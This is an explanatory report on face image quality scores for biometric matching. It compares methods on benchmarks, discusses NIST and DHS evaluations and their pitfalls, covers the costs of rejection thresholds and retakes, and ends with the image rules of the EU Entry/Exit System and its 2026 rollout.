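**ViTNT-FIQA** works on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and refine the description of each patch in a series of blocks. Ozgur, Caldeira and colleagues (2026), in *ViTNT-FIQA*, found that the descriptions of good faces change smoothly from block to block, while those of degraded faces jump about. In its simplest form, the method averages these changes over all patches *p* and blocks *b*, after scaling every description *z* to length 1:

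change = average of ‖z(p, b+1) − z(p, b)‖

A smaller change indicates higher quality. The method needs one forward pass and no training, but it works only with vision transformers, and not every one works well. With CLIP, a transformer trained to match general pictures with text, the average error was more than twice as high as with one trained on faces. The first six blocks carried most of the quality signal.

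*PreFIQs* (Kolf, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) removes some of a matcher's weights and estimates quality from the effect on the embedding, again without training. *ViT-FIQA* (2025) adds an extra input, a "quality token", to a vision transformer and is trained to predict the score from it. *CLIB-FIQA* (2024) trains a model that links images to text, and includes blur, pose, expression, occlusion and illumination as explicit factors. It takes 80 milliseconds per image, which is slow for a method that needs only one pass.

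### How the methods compare

Ozgur, Caldeira and colleagues report the largest recent comparison, covering eight datasets and four matchers, in *Supplementary Material of ViTNT-FIQA*. They drew error-versus-discard curves, which plot the FNMR against the share of images removed, lowest-scored first, and calculated the area under each curve. That area is in effect the average FNMR over all discard shares, so lower is better.

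The table gives this average for the matcher ArcFace at an FMR of 0.1%. IJB-C contains photos and video frames, AgeDB-30 pairs photos taken years apart, CPLFW pairs different head poses, and XQLFW pairs images of very different quality. BRISQUE is a general measure of picture quality, included for comparison.

| Method | Signal | IJB-C | AgeDB-30 | CPLFW | XQLFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | visual distortion | 3.81% | 4.00% | 25.58% | 66.8% |
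| FaceQnet | similarity to a good photo | 2.70% | 1.97% | 15.04% | 58.3% |
| SDD-FIQA | gap between score distributions | 1.86% | 1.86% | 5.17% | 30.9% |
| MagFace | embedding length | 1.71% | 1.56% | 4.92% | 40.2% |
| ViTNT-FIQA | change between blocks | 1.69% | 2.49% | 4.28% | 20.8% |
| GraFIQs | gradients | 1.62% | 1.76% | 4.15% | 20.6% |
| SER-FIQ | stability under dropout | 1.61% | 1.67% | 3.89% | 18.1% |
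| ViT-FIQA | trained quality token | 1.47% | 1.77% | 3.66% | 18.6% |
| CLIB-FIQA | image-text model and named factors | 1.43% | 1.51% | 3.57% | 18.8% |
| CR-FIQA | certainty ratio | 1.38% | 1.59% | 3.60% | 20.8% |
| eDifFIQA | diffusion, refined labels | 1.36% | 1.47% | 3.42% | 19.7% |
| DifFIQA(R) | diffusion | 1.35% | 1.99% | 3.56% | 18.6% |

The best methods perform almost equally well. On IJB-C, only 0.03 percentage points separate DifFIQA(R), eDifFIQA and CR-FIQA, which is too little to base a purchase on. They beat FaceQnet by a wide margin, especially when pose or quality varies widely. MagFace is among the best on AgeDB-30 but poor on XQLFW. The reverse is true of ViTNT-FIQA, which does worse than even FaceQnet on AgeDB-30. Operators should therefore judge a method on images like those they expect.

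SER-FIQ's first place on XQLFW deserves little weight because the dataset's image-quality labels rely on SER-FIQ scores, which may favour the method.

Averages over all discard shares include cases in which the system discards most of its images, which few operators would accept. Babnik and colleagues looked only at discard shares up to 20%. The next table shows the average drop in FNMR over that range, compared with keeping every image. The figures are means over eight datasets with the matcher AdaFace, again at an FMR of 0.1%.

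| Method | Average fall in FNMR | Passes through the network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| eDifFIQA | 24.2% | 1 | 10 ms |
| CR-FIQA | 23.4% | 1 | 9 ms |
| CLIB-FIQA | 23.4% | 1 | 80 ms |
| FROQ | 21.2% | 1 | 11 ms |
| FaceQAN | 18.7% | 10 forward, 10 backward | 352 ms |
| SER-FIQ | 18.1% | 100 | 118 ms |
| MagFace | 17.6% | 1 | 8 ms |
| GraFIQs | 17.1% | 1 forward, 1 backward | 56 ms |
| SDD-FIQA | 16.8% | 1 | 5 ms |
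| PCNet | 10.5% | 1 | 14 ms |

Both research groups compared their own methods with others, so their choices may have favoured their own work. Even so, eDifFIQA, CR-FIQA and CLIB-FIQA did well in both comparisons, so they are sensible first candidates for an operator who can use a ready-made scoring network. FROQ is slightly less accurate but more practical for an operator who can access the matcher's layers and does not want to train or run a second network.

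PCNet's poor result shows that a plausible training rule does not guarantee a useful quality score. On one dataset, Adience, the average error over the first 20% of discards with PCNet was 0.3% higher than without any discards.

### Why a score may not suit another matcher

A label derived from a matcher reflects that matcher's weaknesses as well as the image's defects. Suppose matcher A fails on faces in surgical masks, while matcher B was trained on many masked faces and recognises them well. Filtering images by a score trained on A's results will reject masked faces that B could have recognised. If B is more sensitive to blur than A, it will also accept blurred images on which B fails. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues used three matchers for FaceQnet's labels because they expected a score based on one matcher to predict that matcher's errors very well, but possibly not those of others.

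Quality scores transfer well between research matchers on average. In Babnik and colleagues' test, eDifFIQA reduced the FNMR by 24% to 25% with each of four matchers when averaged over the eight datasets. The reduction varied more on poor images. On XQLFW, it was 28.5% with SwinFace, 24.1% with AdaFace, 19.0% with ArcFace and 11.7% with CurricularFace.

A quality score developed together with a matcher can have an advantage on that matcher. Belabbaci and colleagues trained a matcher and its quality score as one system, then compared the score with nine others on that matcher. On each of four datasets, the area under the score's error-versus-discard curve, up to 30% discarded, was 6% to 11% smaller than the best rival's. The researchers describe the learned quality as "inherently model-specific" and did not test it on other matchers.

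However, a quality score from the same model as the matcher does not always give the best result. When Ozgur and colleagues used a MagFace model as the matcher, MagFace's own score gave an average FNMR of 1.95% on IJB-C, while CR-FIQA's score gave 1.63%.

Thresholds transfer between matchers less easily than rankings do. Babnik and colleagues found that FROQ's scores had similar distributions on three matchers but a much narrower one on SwinFace. A threshold that rejected 5% of images with one matcher could therefore reject almost none, or far too many, with another. A software update to the matcher can cause the same problem, so an operator should recheck both the score's ranking and the threshold after each update. The matchers in these benchmarks are all research models, so it is unclear how well the scores work with a commercial product.

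### Scores for visual appeal

General image quality software predicts how good a picture looks to people, which can differ from how useful it is to a matcher. A photo of someone in dark glasses, for example, can look good but be hard to match. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Deep Insight into Measuring Face Image Utility* that general measures can also score the whole picture, whereas face-specific ones use the aligned face. A messy background may therefore affect a general score.

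Using visual quality to reject images can raise the error rate. In the FunFace tests, Babnik and colleagues discarded images from XQLFW in order of their quality scores. AdaFace's FNMR went up when they used BRISQUE scores and down when they used CR-FIQA scores. The FNMR can rise because it is a share of the comparisons that remain. If the software removes photos that look bad but would have matched, and keeps photos that look good but fail, failures make up a larger share of the remaining comparisons.

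The dataset in *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how far the two kinds of quality can diverge. It contains 5,004 face images taken by three models of security camera at indoor, outdoor and traffic sites, by day and night. The cameras were mounted 2.5 to 3.5 metres above the ground and switched on automatic face enhancement in bad conditions. One hundred people rated the images, with about 25 judging each one for noise, sharpness, colour, contrast, fidelity and overall quality.

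The researchers measured how closely each program's ranking of the images matched the human raters' ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For overall quality, SER-FIQ scored 0.47 and SDD-FIQA 0.59, even though the researchers had retrained SDD-FIQA on this dataset. DSL-FIQA, which was designed to predict human ratings of faces, scored 0.94. SER-FIQ and SDD-FIQA were built for face matching, so their lower correlation with human ratings is not a flaw. The study did not test whether any of the scores predicted recognition errors, so these figures do not show that DSL-FIQA is a better choice for a quality gate.

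"Fidelity" also has a narrower meaning in this dataset than in the ISO standard. Raters judged only whether a face contained unnatural or invented details, and they saw each image without any other photo of the person. They could notice a smeared eye or a second mouth, but they couldn't tell if enhancement had changed the shape of someone's nose in a realistic way.

The dataset is still useful for developing software that flags visible enhancement errors or picks a clear frame for a human viewer. Web photos may be poor training data for rating surveillance images. Two leading rating predictors trained on web photos of faces reached an agreement of only 0.55 to 0.60 with the raters when tested on the surveillance images. Real surveillance footage can be even harder, since the dataset excludes faces smaller than 96 by 96 pixels, heads turned by more than 60 degrees and faces largely covered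 by hands or other objects.

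## Testing whether a quality score predicts recognition errors

A quality score is useful for rejecting images only if the matcher fails more often on low-scored images than on high-scored ones. Researchers usually check this with an error-versus-discard curve, which shows how the false non-match rate (FNMR) changes as they discard the lowest-scored images. The faster the FNMR falls, the better the score predicts failures.

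### Drawing the curve

Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, illustrates the method with eight probe images, each compared with a reference image of the same person. The matcher accepts five of the pairs and wrongly rejects three:

| Quality score of probe | Similarity score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | yes |
| 94 | 0.91 | yes |
| 74 | 0.60 | no |
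| 68 | 0.85 | yes |
| 57 | 0.81 | yes |
| 32 | 0.72 | no |
| 29 | 0.90 | yes |
| 27 | 0.57 | no |

The next table shows how the FNMR changes as the lowest-scored pairs are discarded one at a time. The last column gives the FNMR for a perfect quality score, which would rank the three failures below all the other images.

| Pairs discarded | Failures among remaining pairs | FNMR | FNMR with a perfect score |
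|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |

The FNMR rises at three of the six steps, although discarding images never adds a failure. The second image to go, with a quality of 29, had matched well, so the same two failures are now spread over six pairs instead of seven. If *F* of *N* pairs fail, and the next *n* pairs to be discarded contain *f* failures, then:

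new FNMR = (F − f) / (N − n)

This failure rate is higher than before whenever f/n is smaller than F/N, that is, when the discarded pairs failed less often than the whole set. A score unrelated to recognition errors would discard failures and successes in proportion, so on average its curve would be flat. If the curve rises over a long stretch, the score is worse than an unrelated one, because it is removing the better images.

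If an operator in the example rejects every image with a quality below 50, the image with a quality of 74 passes the check but fails to match, and the image with a quality of 29 is rejected although it would have matched. Each mistake affects one image in eight. Grother and colleagues call these shares the incorrect sample acceptance rate and the incorrect sample rejection rate. In one of their examples, raising the incorrect rejection rate from 0.01% to 1% reduced the incorrect acceptance rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. They left open whether an operator could accept losing 1% of its images in this way.

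### How NIST runs the test

NIST's evaluation uses photos from border crossings. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes two versions:

| | Entry-to-visa | Kiosk-to-entry |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | webcam photo taken on arrival at an airport | kiosk photo |
| Reference | good photo, like those in visa applications | webcam photo taken on arrival at an airport |
| Share of probes discarded | 1% and 5% | 20% |

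NIST uses 15 accurate matchers, each from a different developer, and sets the recognition threshold so that their false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1%. The quality software being tested scores the probe images. NIST discards those with the lowest scores and recalculates the FNMR, averaged over the 15 matchers. Yang and colleagues explain that if the software cannot find a face in an image, NIST gives that image the lowest score the software assigned to any image. Some of the software's success may therefore come from its face detector.

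With a perfect quality score, discarding the lowest-scoring 1% of photos would remove all the errors. No software can quite achieve this unless all 15 matchers fail on the same photos. If each matcher fails on 1% of photos, but their failures together cover 2%, discarding 1% leaves some errors. Some failures are also unrelated to the probe's quality. Grother recommends leaving out pairs of photos taken many years apart, because ageing lowers similarity scores even when both photos are excellent.

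NIST also repeats the entry-to-visa test with thresholds that give an initial FNMR of 0.5%, 2% or 5%. Quality software does best at 0.5%, when only the least recognisable images fail. At 5%, many borderline images also fail, and the relative improvement is smaller.

Kiosk photos are harder for the software. They vary in pose and lighting, and often have cluttered backgrounds. Both tests started from the same error rate, but Yang found that discarding 5% of the kiosk photos generally left a higher FNMR than discarding 5% of the airport webcam photos.

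### The leaderboard

In the August 2025 results, software from the Irish-American company Daon came first among 56 programs on the entry-to-visa test with 5% discarded. It reduced the FNMR from 1% to 0.30%, according to Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*. In September, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests resume* reported that a program from the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD did best with 1% discarded, and that one from the Chinese company Pixel Solutions led on kiosk photos.

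Daon's software found most of the failures, but only by discarding many more photos that would have matched. With 100,000 photos and an FNMR of 1%, there are 1,000 failures. Discarding 5% leaves 95,000 photos, of which 0.30%, or 285, still fail. The 5,000 discarded photos therefore contained 715 failures and 4,285 photos that would have matched. These figures are averages over the 15 matchers. Daon also gives an "efficiency" of 14.01, which appears to be the fall in FNMR divided by the share discarded (0.70 / 5 = 14%).

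Progress has been slow. Programs submitted by Intema and Idemia in 2022 and by secunet in 2023 were still in the top five in several categories in September 2025.

One of secunet's 2023 submissions, a MagFace network, provides OFIQ's unified quality score. It reduced the FNMR the most in Yang's comparison of three secunet submissions. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) calls OFIQ the best performer on NIST's error-versus-discard curves, but Busch, a professor at Hochschule Darmstadt, is one of the tool's main advocates. Other companies' programs led all three categories of the 2025 leaderboard, so it is safer to call OFIQ's score competitive with commercial products.

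### The US Department of Homeland Security study

*On the Utility of the Open Source Facial Image Quality Tool…*, a study from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same score. Yevgeniy Sirotin, Jerry Tipton and John Howard of the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that tests biometric systems for DHS, wrote it with Arun Vemury of DHS.

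The researchers tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value 'extremely limited' for its biometrics use cases*, they reached four main conclusions:

- The systems matched faces with high accuracy even when OFIQ rated their quality as very low.
- Filtering out low-scored images "did not substantially reduce error rates".
- In some cases, taking another photo cost time and resources without improving quality significantly.
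- The score could still help to choose the best of several images of a person.

Biometric Update does not report error rates, sample sizes or the share of images discarded, so it is hard to say how small the benefit was or how many low-scored faces the conclusions are based on.

Busch replied at a meeting of OFIQ users in early 2026. According to Biometric Update, he argued that the size of the dataset and the choice of systems, which came from 15 vendors, made the study less applicable to the group's goals. A small dataset would make it hard to measure a change in an error rate that is already low. If a system fails on 10 of 1,000 people and filtering reduces this to 7, the difference could easily be due to chance.

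A small dataset is a weaker objection to the finding that low-scored faces usually match. In NIST's test, about one in seven of the photos that Daon's software discarded would have failed. If the faces that OFIQ scored lowest in the DHS study failed as often, even 100 of them would include about 14 failures, which would be hard to mistake for high accuracy.

The study's results are compatible with image capture being a major cause of errors. After DHS's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, a test of capture and matching systems, a DHS representative said that face recognition matched 95% of people correctly and that 75% of the observed errors were due to image capture problems, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool*. The study concerns whether OFIQ's score can identify the photos that cause such errors.

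### Why NIST and DHS can both be right

NIST sets the initial FNMR at 1% for every matcher, which makes quality scores easy to compare. In practice, an operator sets the threshold to limit false matches, and the FNMR depends on that threshold. With a very accurate matcher and cooperative travellers, it may be far below 1%. If it were 0.1%, 100 of 100,000 travellers would fail to match. If discarding the lowest-scoring 5% of photos removed the same proportion of failures as it did with Daon's score, it would prevent about 72 failures but also reject about 4,928 photos that would have matched. The score would be of little use as a filter, even though it ranked photos as well as it did in NIST's test.

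Quality scores are therefore less useful with better matchers. Singal (2026) draws the same connection in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, citing tests by NIST, DHS and the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) in which poor scores did not always predict matching failures.

A quality score can also predict the average result for a group of images but be wrong about many individual ones. In NIST's 2021 tests, Grother and colleagues sorted photos into 13 quality bands. The median similarity score of same-person pairs rose from band to band, but similarity scores within a band often varied widely. An agency could still use such a quality score to identify which of its offices takes the worst photos, even if many low-scoring photos were matched correctly.

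Error rates also depend on the source of the photos. Grother and colleagues used one matcher to search a gallery of 1.6 million images for the people in photos from 11 DHS activities. The share of searches that missed the right person ranged from 0.37% to 28.23% across these sources, so a quality filter has far more errors to remove at the worst source than at the best.

Even the effect of a single property can depend on the camera. Sirotin (2021) described earlier work in which his group tested one matcher with 11 capture systems. Same-person similarity scores were higher for people with lighter faces, but the size of this effect varied between systems. Results from one set of cameras may therefore not apply to another.

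The main reason for the disagreement may be that OFIQ's supporters have a different use in mind. At a checkpoint, the system often already has a reference photo of the traveller, so it can compare the new photo with that one and ask for another only if they do not match. Grother and colleagues made this point in 2021, when they called a match result "the ultimate quality indicator". A quality score is more useful when there is nothing to compare the photo with, as when someone enrols for the first time.

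Enrolment is central to the European case for OFIQ. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, stores a facial image of each traveller. A shared open-source score would let the 29 participating countries apply the same standard without depending on one vendor. Stratmann, of BSI, said large databases need very high image quality, but warned that a system that takes too long could cost too much, according to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*.

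The argument for using OFIQ at enrolment is reasonable, but NIST's test supports it only indirectly. NIST scores newly taken probes and compares them with good reference photos, so the test does not measure how many errors an agency would avoid over several years by rejecting poor reference photos. eu-LISA had not yet integrated OFIQ into its systems in early 2026, so they could not provide that evidence either.

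Choosing the best of several images is easier than filtering, because the software only has to rank photos of one person taken moments apart and does not need a threshold that works for everyone. The DHS researchers could therefore reject OFIQ as a filter and still recommend it for choosing the best image.

### How these tests can mislead

**Counting only false non-matches.** An error-versus-discard curve usually shows only the FNMR, but discarding images can also change the FMR. Suppose 10,000 different-person comparisons include 10 false matches, an FMR of 0.10%. If none of those 10 are among the 1,000 comparisons with the worst images, discarding the 1,000 raises the FMR to 0.11%. Discarding could also lower the FMR, since two badly degraded images of different people may match each other. Neither effect would show up in NIST's curves.

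Adding the two error rates together does not necessarily help. Wani, Babnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Error-vs-Discard Characteristic*, tried a combined rate:

combined error = λ × FMR + (1 − λ) × FNMR

The weight λ is set at 0.5, so both rates count equally. But with an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 5%, the combined error is 2.55%, and doubling the FMR raises it only to 2.60%. An operator concerned about false matches should therefore look at the FMR separately.

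**Discarding too many images.** When researchers compare the areas under two curves, the result can depend on where they stop. Consider two invented quality scores:

| | FNMR at 0% discarded | 5% | 20% | 50% | Average up to 20% | Average up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.48% | 0.43% |
| Score B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.64% | 0.35% |

Score B does better when averaged over rejection rates up to 50%, but Score A does much better at 5%. Busch recommends measuring the area under the curve only up to 20%, and Wani and colleagues stop at 30%. Even these ranges are too wide for an operator that can reject only 2% of images, which should look at the curve at 2%.

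**Tied scores.** The order in which images with tied scores are discarded can change the FNMR. In another example from Grother and colleagues, eight images have quality scores of 20, 22, 39, 42, 48, 48, 55 and 57, and one of the two images scoring 48 fails to match. Discarding the four lowest-scored images leaves one failure among four, an FNMR of 25%. Discarding the failing image next lowers the FNMR to 0%, while discarding the matching image with the same score raises it to 33%.

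NIST breaks ties at random, which is fair to developers but does not reflect how a quality threshold works in practice. If 8% of images share the lowest score, an operator using a threshold can reject all 8% or none of them, but not just 5%. Ties are common when software rounds its scores. According to Busch's website, OFIQ's unified score is a whole number from 0 to 100, so in a set of three million photos, an average of about 30,000 share each score.

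A test set that mixes passport photos with unrecognisable blurs is too easy, because almost any measure of blur will produce a steep curve. The same measure may be useless at a border gate, where most photos are fairly good and the operator needs to find the few that will fail. A test set with hardly any failures is also a problem. With 3,000 same-person pairs and an FNMR of 0.2%, there are only six failures, so catching one more or one fewer can change how the quality scores rank.

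Many academic tests recalculate the matcher's threshold each time they discard images, to keep the FMR at, say, 0.1%. With 10,000 different-person pairs, the 10 most similar pairs determine that threshold. If discarding leaves 4,000 pairs, only four determine it. When Wani and colleagues applied the thresholds that resulted from discarding to the full test sets, the FMR was often several hundred percent away from its target. NIST avoids this problem by keeping its thresholds fixed.

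Filtering by two different quality scores also removes different images, which leaves different test sets. The difference is greater when some people have more photos than others, because discarding a photo of someone with 20 photos removes 19 same-person pairs, while discarding a photo of someone with two removes only one.

These flaws may affect the error rates more than the ranking of quality scores. Wani and colleagues tested 15 scores on five datasets with four matchers. They tried keeping the threshold fixed, discarding same-person and different-person pairs in constant proportions, and doing both. The ranking hardly changed, and FROQ, which some of the same researchers developed, had the best average rank each time.

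The ranking changed much more when they stopped discarding images. Their alternative, Rank Consistency Evaluation, ranks all images by how many errors each one causes at a fixed threshold and breaks ties by how clearly the matcher separates the right person from others. It then compares this ranking with the one from the quality score. With *d* for the difference between an image's two ranks, *N* for the number of images and *w* for an optional weight:

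consistency = 1 − 6 Σ w d² / [(N² − 1) Σ w]

A result of 1 means the rankings are identical. In Yang's example, the quality score puts six of the eight images in the right place. The images with quality scores of 74 and 29 are each four places out, so with equal weights, the result is 1 − (6 × 32) / (63 × 8) = 0.62. If the weights increase steeply for images that cause more errors, as in one of the researchers' settings, the result falls to 0.56, because one of the misplaced images is a failure with a high quality score.

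Recent methods that did well on error-versus-discard curves often did considerably worse on this measure, which is a reason for caution about small differences between methods on those curves. The curves are still useful because a quality gate only needs to identify bad photos, whereas the new measure, with equal weights, penalises confusing two excellent photos as much as confusing two bad ones. The new measure also ignores how large the error rates are.

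In NIST's 2021 tests, quality software from Paravision and Rank One predicted some failures of its own developer's matcher. None of the programs tested was effective at predicting the failures of other developers' matchers. So a vendor that tests its quality score only with its own matcher can report a result that a customer with a different matcher will not get. NIST reduces this bias by averaging over matchers from many developers, but an average can hide a poor result for any one of them.

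Wayman (2022), of DHS's Office of Biometric Identity Management, lists cases that need a broader approach than an error-versus-discard curve, such as when policy forbids discarding images or when a decision depends on several comparisons. When discarding is allowed, an operator can get the most relevant curve by using its own matcher at its usual threshold, on photos from its own cameras. It should keep the low-scored images during the trial and compare them anyway, since otherwise it cannot know how many would have matched.

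## Setting the rejection threshold and handling rejected images

A discard curve shows how many failures a quality score can catch. Whether they are worth catching depends on how burdensome a retake is and what happens when a bad photo gets through.

### What a gate costs at a checkpoint

Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers go through a checkpoint where the matcher has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. Without a quality gate, 100 of them fail to match and need another photo.

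Suppose the operator adds a gate that rejects the lowest-scored 5% of photos and, like the best program in NIST's test, leaves an FNMR of 0.30%. The gate sends 500 people back for a retake. Of the 9,500 whose photos it accepts, about 29 fail to match. The 500 rejected photos therefore include about 71 that would have failed and 429 that would have matched.

| | No gate | Gate rejecting 5% |
|---|---|---|
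| Retakes before any comparison | 0 | 500 |
| Retakes after a failed match | 100 | 29 |
| Total retakes | 100 | 529 |
| People still unmatched after one retake | 20 | 20 |

The last row assumes that one in five people with a failing first photo fails again, and that the 429 people with good photos match on their second attempt. The gate then leaves as many people unmatched as no gate would, but needs five times as many retakes, which take 88 minutes instead of 17 at ten seconds each.

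When the system already has a good reference photo and can compare new photos with it immediately, it is more efficient to compare first and retake only after a failed match. Checking quality first might still save time if the comparison runs on a slow remote server.

### Choosing the threshold

In this example, the gate requires about seven retakes for each failure it catches, but this is an average over photos that differ widely. The counts below are invented to fit the totals above.

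| Quality score | Photos | Would fail to match | Share failing | Retakes per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 10–19 | 150 | 20 | 13% | 7.5 |
| 20–29 | 250 | 11 | 4.4% | 23 |
| 30–39 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 40–100 | 9,000 | 21 | 0.2% | 429 |

Half of the gate's 500 retakes come from the 20–29 band, which contains only 11 of the 71 failures. An operator can decide band by band. Rejecting a photo is worthwhile if:

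p × s × C > R

Here *p* is the chance that a photo with this score will fail, *s* is the chance that a retake fixes the problem, *C* is the cost of a failure that gets through and *R* is the cost of a retake.

Suppose a retake takes ten seconds and fixes 80% of failing photos. If a failed match leads to a two-minute check by an officer, C is 12 times R and rejection is worthwhile when *p* is above 10.4%, so the operator should reject photos scoring below 20. If each failure takes ten minutes to resolve, the limit falls to 2.1% and the threshold rises to 30. If a failed match leads only to one more retake, *p* would have to be above 125%, which is impossible, so no photo is worth rejecting in advance.

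NIST points out that wrongly rejecting a good photo adds to costs immediately, while wrongly accepting a bad one leads to recognition errors later.

The operator has to measure the failure shares in its own trial, which needs enough failures in each band. A band with 11 failures could easily have had 5 or 17 in another sample of the same size, so a small trial supports only a rough threshold.

### Enrolment, searches and false matches

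**Enrolment.** When a person enrols, there is often no failed match to reveal a bad image, and the harm from accepting one grows with every later visit. If a poor reference causes six failures, each as bad as 12 retakes, C is 72 times R. Rejecting an image is then worthwhile when *p* is above 1.7%. If references failed at the rates in the table, the threshold would be 30 instead of 20. Grother suggests software could warn anyone about to add a poor image to an authoritative database.

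**Searches (1:N).** In a search, a missed match looks the same as a correct result for somebody who is not in the gallery. In verification, staff know that something needs checking when a genuine traveller fails to match, because the traveller is still at the desk with a passport. But suppose an agency searches its records to find out whether a new applicant has already registered under another name. If a blurred photo prevents the match, the agency sees no hits and has no reason to ask for a retake, so it needs to check quality before the search.

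An operator who requests a retake only after a failed match will miss poor images that wrongly match another person. Heavily degraded faces and small faces that have been enlarged can resemble other people's photos (see the first section). The operator can catch these images with a minimum face size or a test for unrecognisable images, without raising the threshold for everybody.

Retakes after a failed match also give an impostor more chances to be accepted. With a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05% per attempt, three independent attempts raise the chance of a false match to about 0.15%.

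### Handling a rejected image

References should generally meet stricter requirements than probes. According to Grother's slides, a 2022 draft of the ISO/IEC quality standard required checks for head pose, open eyes and underexposure for identity-document photos, but made them optional for probes that a system would compare immediately. It required the overall quality score and the distance between the eyes for both.

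Choosing the best frame from a short recording can avoid many retakes. A camera that records for two seconds can skip the frames in which the traveller blinked or moved. This does not help with defects that are present in every frame, such as dark glasses or a bright window behind the traveller.

**Specific feedback** makes a retake more likely to work. *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think*, from the consortium behind the EU-funded EINSTEIN research project, argues that systems should identify which requirement a photo failed and explain how to fix the problem. eu-LISA's *Interoperability of the EU large scale IT Systems* (2022) describes messages in the agency's quality tool for the Entry/Exit System (EES) that tell people to remove glasses or a mask, look straight ahead, or not smile. But for bad lighting or a low overall score, the message is only "Recapture if possible".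 Travellers can do little about the lighting, so a warning about it would be more useful to staff.

**A limit on retries** prevents people from repeating a process that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose 60% of 500 rejected people pass on the second attempt, 30% of the remainder pass on the third, and 10% of those still left pass on the fourth. Then 300 people pass on the second attempt and 60 on the third, but the fourth requires 140 more photos for 14 people to pass. An operator with figures like these might stop after three attempts. People with an injury or another condition they cannot change should go directly to the fallback.

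**A fallback** can be another biometric, such as fingerprints, or a check by an officer. It should be at least as reliable as the face comparison, because some people may want the comparison to fail. Grother lists turning the head, pulling a face, covering part of the face and moving during capture among the ways to evade recognition. A quality check can reject images spoiled in these ways, but if the fallback is lax, someone could still evade recognition by repeatedly failing the check on purpose.

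### The EU Entry/Exit System's image rules

The EES registers people from outside the EU who enter the Schengen area for short stays. Blanco (2023), presenting eu-LISA's plans, reported that none of the systems the agency was already running in 2023 used face recognition. Those systems had rules about data formats but no explicit quality requirements, so image quality depended entirely on member states.

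The EES has much more detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019):

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size of live image | 600 × 800 to 1,200 × 1,600 pixels |
| Distance between the eyes | at least 120 pixels |
| Compression | no more than 20 to 1 |
| Colour | live enrolment photos must be in colour |
| Face verification | FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05% |
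| Identification by face and fingerprints | fewer than 1% of matches missed, at a false positive identification rate of 0.1% |
| Failure to enrol | target of zero |

The decision leaves the quality threshold to separate technical specifications. National authorities must check each photo when they take it, before sending it to the central system.

A live photo used only to verify someone against a stored image does not have to meet the threshold. The Commission gives "practical reasons" for this exception and notes that a successful match would require sufficient quality anyway. This fits the calculation above, since a failed match will reveal most unusable live photos.

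Cameras that record a stream must run long enough to select the best image, and an operator taking single photos must take a "sufficient amount" of them. The rules set no maximum for faces, but they recommend up to three attempts in total for fingerprints.

In exceptional cases, if staff cannot get a good enough live photo, they can take the image from the passport's chip after checking the chip electronically. They cannot use a scan of the printed passport page. They can later replace a chip image or a poor live photo with a better one, but only after verifying the traveller's identity biometrically.

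A strict threshold would conflict with the target of enrolling everyone, so the EES does not treat a low score as a final rejection. In the design eu-LISA presented before the launch, the central system accepts a poor face image with a warning and stores its quality value. It uses only images above the threshold in 1:N searches, but the poor image remains available for 1:1 verification.

This avoids turning people away, but someone with a poor face image becomes harder to find in a search. Fingerprints reduce that risk, since ordinary EES searches use four fingerprints, with or without a face image. But poor fingerprints are also excluded from these searches, so someone whose face and fingerprint images are both poor could be missed.

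The EES may also be able to catch the same number of poor references with fewer retakes by using a better quality score than the vendor's. eu-LISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the vendor's score with OFIQ on the EU's shared biometric matching system, which the vendor supplies. OFIQ predicted the system's accuracy significantly better, according to Biometric Update.

### How the EES operates in practice

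The EES became fully operational on 10 April 2026 after a staged start, according to the European Commission. By then, it had registered more than 52 million entries and exits, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU border system replaces passport stamps with biometrics* (2026).

Some travellers did not have a photo taken even after the system became "fully operational". A Commission spokesperson told International Airport Review (2026) that countries could partly suspend the system for 90 days after the rollout, with a possible 60-day extension for the summer peak. In August, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were switching it off when too many people arrived, so some passengers' biometrics were not collected.

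The option to suspend biometric collection for up to six hours expired on 6 September. Corry (2026), in *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*, reported that average waits were then about 13 minutes, but queues in Prague had reached two and a half hours. The next day, Rowland (2026), in *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*, reported that the port of Dover had not yet started biometric checks.

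At least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, reportedly received informal approval to keep suspending biometric collection at some border crossings (Deccan Chronicle, *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks*, 2026). Corry (2026), in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, found no fixed end date for this arrangement.

Suspending collection leaves the system without a new photo, which is worse for later recognition than accepting a mediocre one with a warning. Border authorities therefore have to consider whether the time spent on retakes could lengthen queues enough to stop collection altogether.

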